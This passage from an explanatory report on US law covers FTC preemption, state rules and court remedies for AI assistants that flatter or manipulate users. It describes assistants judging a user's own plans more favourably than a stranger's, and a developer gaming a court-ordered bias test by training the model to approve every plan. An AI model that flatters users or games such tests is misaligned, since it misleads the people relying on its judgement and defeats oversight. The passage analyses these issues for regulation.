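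The argument is weak. Courts usually find a conflict if a company cannot obey both the state and federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. ICLE, which shares some of the FTC's dislike of state AI rules, knows of no state AI rule that makes it impossible to obey both. The disclosure route in the FTC's own draft supports ICLE on this point, since a company could follow the state's rule and tell its customers that it does. State consumer statutes have also operated alongside the FTC Act for decades. The ACLU adds that judges compare the two laws for themselves and do not rely on an agency's "mere assertion" of a conflict.

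Most state rules against manipulation would survive even if courts accepted the FTC's theory. New York's ban on abusive practices does not require anyone to alter a true answer. A company that complied by having its assistant tell the pensioner his letters were safe, or judge the restaurant plan as it would a stranger's, would make the assistant more accurate.

A rule that made assistants withhold true information would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If a state forbade a seller's assistant to mention the danger of falls to a frightened customer such as Helen, the company could argue that the state had ordered it to alter a truthful output. It would also have a good First Amendment objection. A rule requiring the assistant to state the price and give her a day to change her mind would be much easier to defend.

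Congress could override state rules directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump's order calls for a new federal statute, though one that would leave state child-safety laws in place. In its 2026 comment on the FTC's draft, ICLE still described that statute as something the order contemplated.

State judges will rule on many of these defences. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

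### What a court could order

A company that loses a case may have to stop the practice, return the money and pay a penalty. Its state of mind matters more to these remedies than to liability. Under the 2010 Act, the maximum penalty per day is $5,000 for an ordinary violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one, before adjustment for inflation. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general ban. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it has also had to seek refunds through a slower process, in which it must show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. In subscription cases, it can use a quicker process under ROSCA.

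Florida's attorney general has proposed legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

An order to drop a sales instruction is simple to follow, because the company can delete the instruction. An order not to flatter is much harder to write. A federal court must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and nobody could tell from the word "flatter" whether an assistant may call Carl's poem lovely. A sweeping ban on praise would also raise the free-speech objection again. To comply, the developer would have to retrain the model rather than remove a line of code, and may end up with a model that finds fault with everything.

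A workable order would set a test and a limit. For example, a court could require the company to give each new version of the model 1,000 business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model approves 62% of the plans when they are the user's and 41% when they are a stranger's, the court could require the company to reduce that gap from 21 percentage points to below three.

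The company could cheat by training the model to approve everyone's plans, so independent experts should also check a sample of the assessments. If a new version fails, the company can keep using the old one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.
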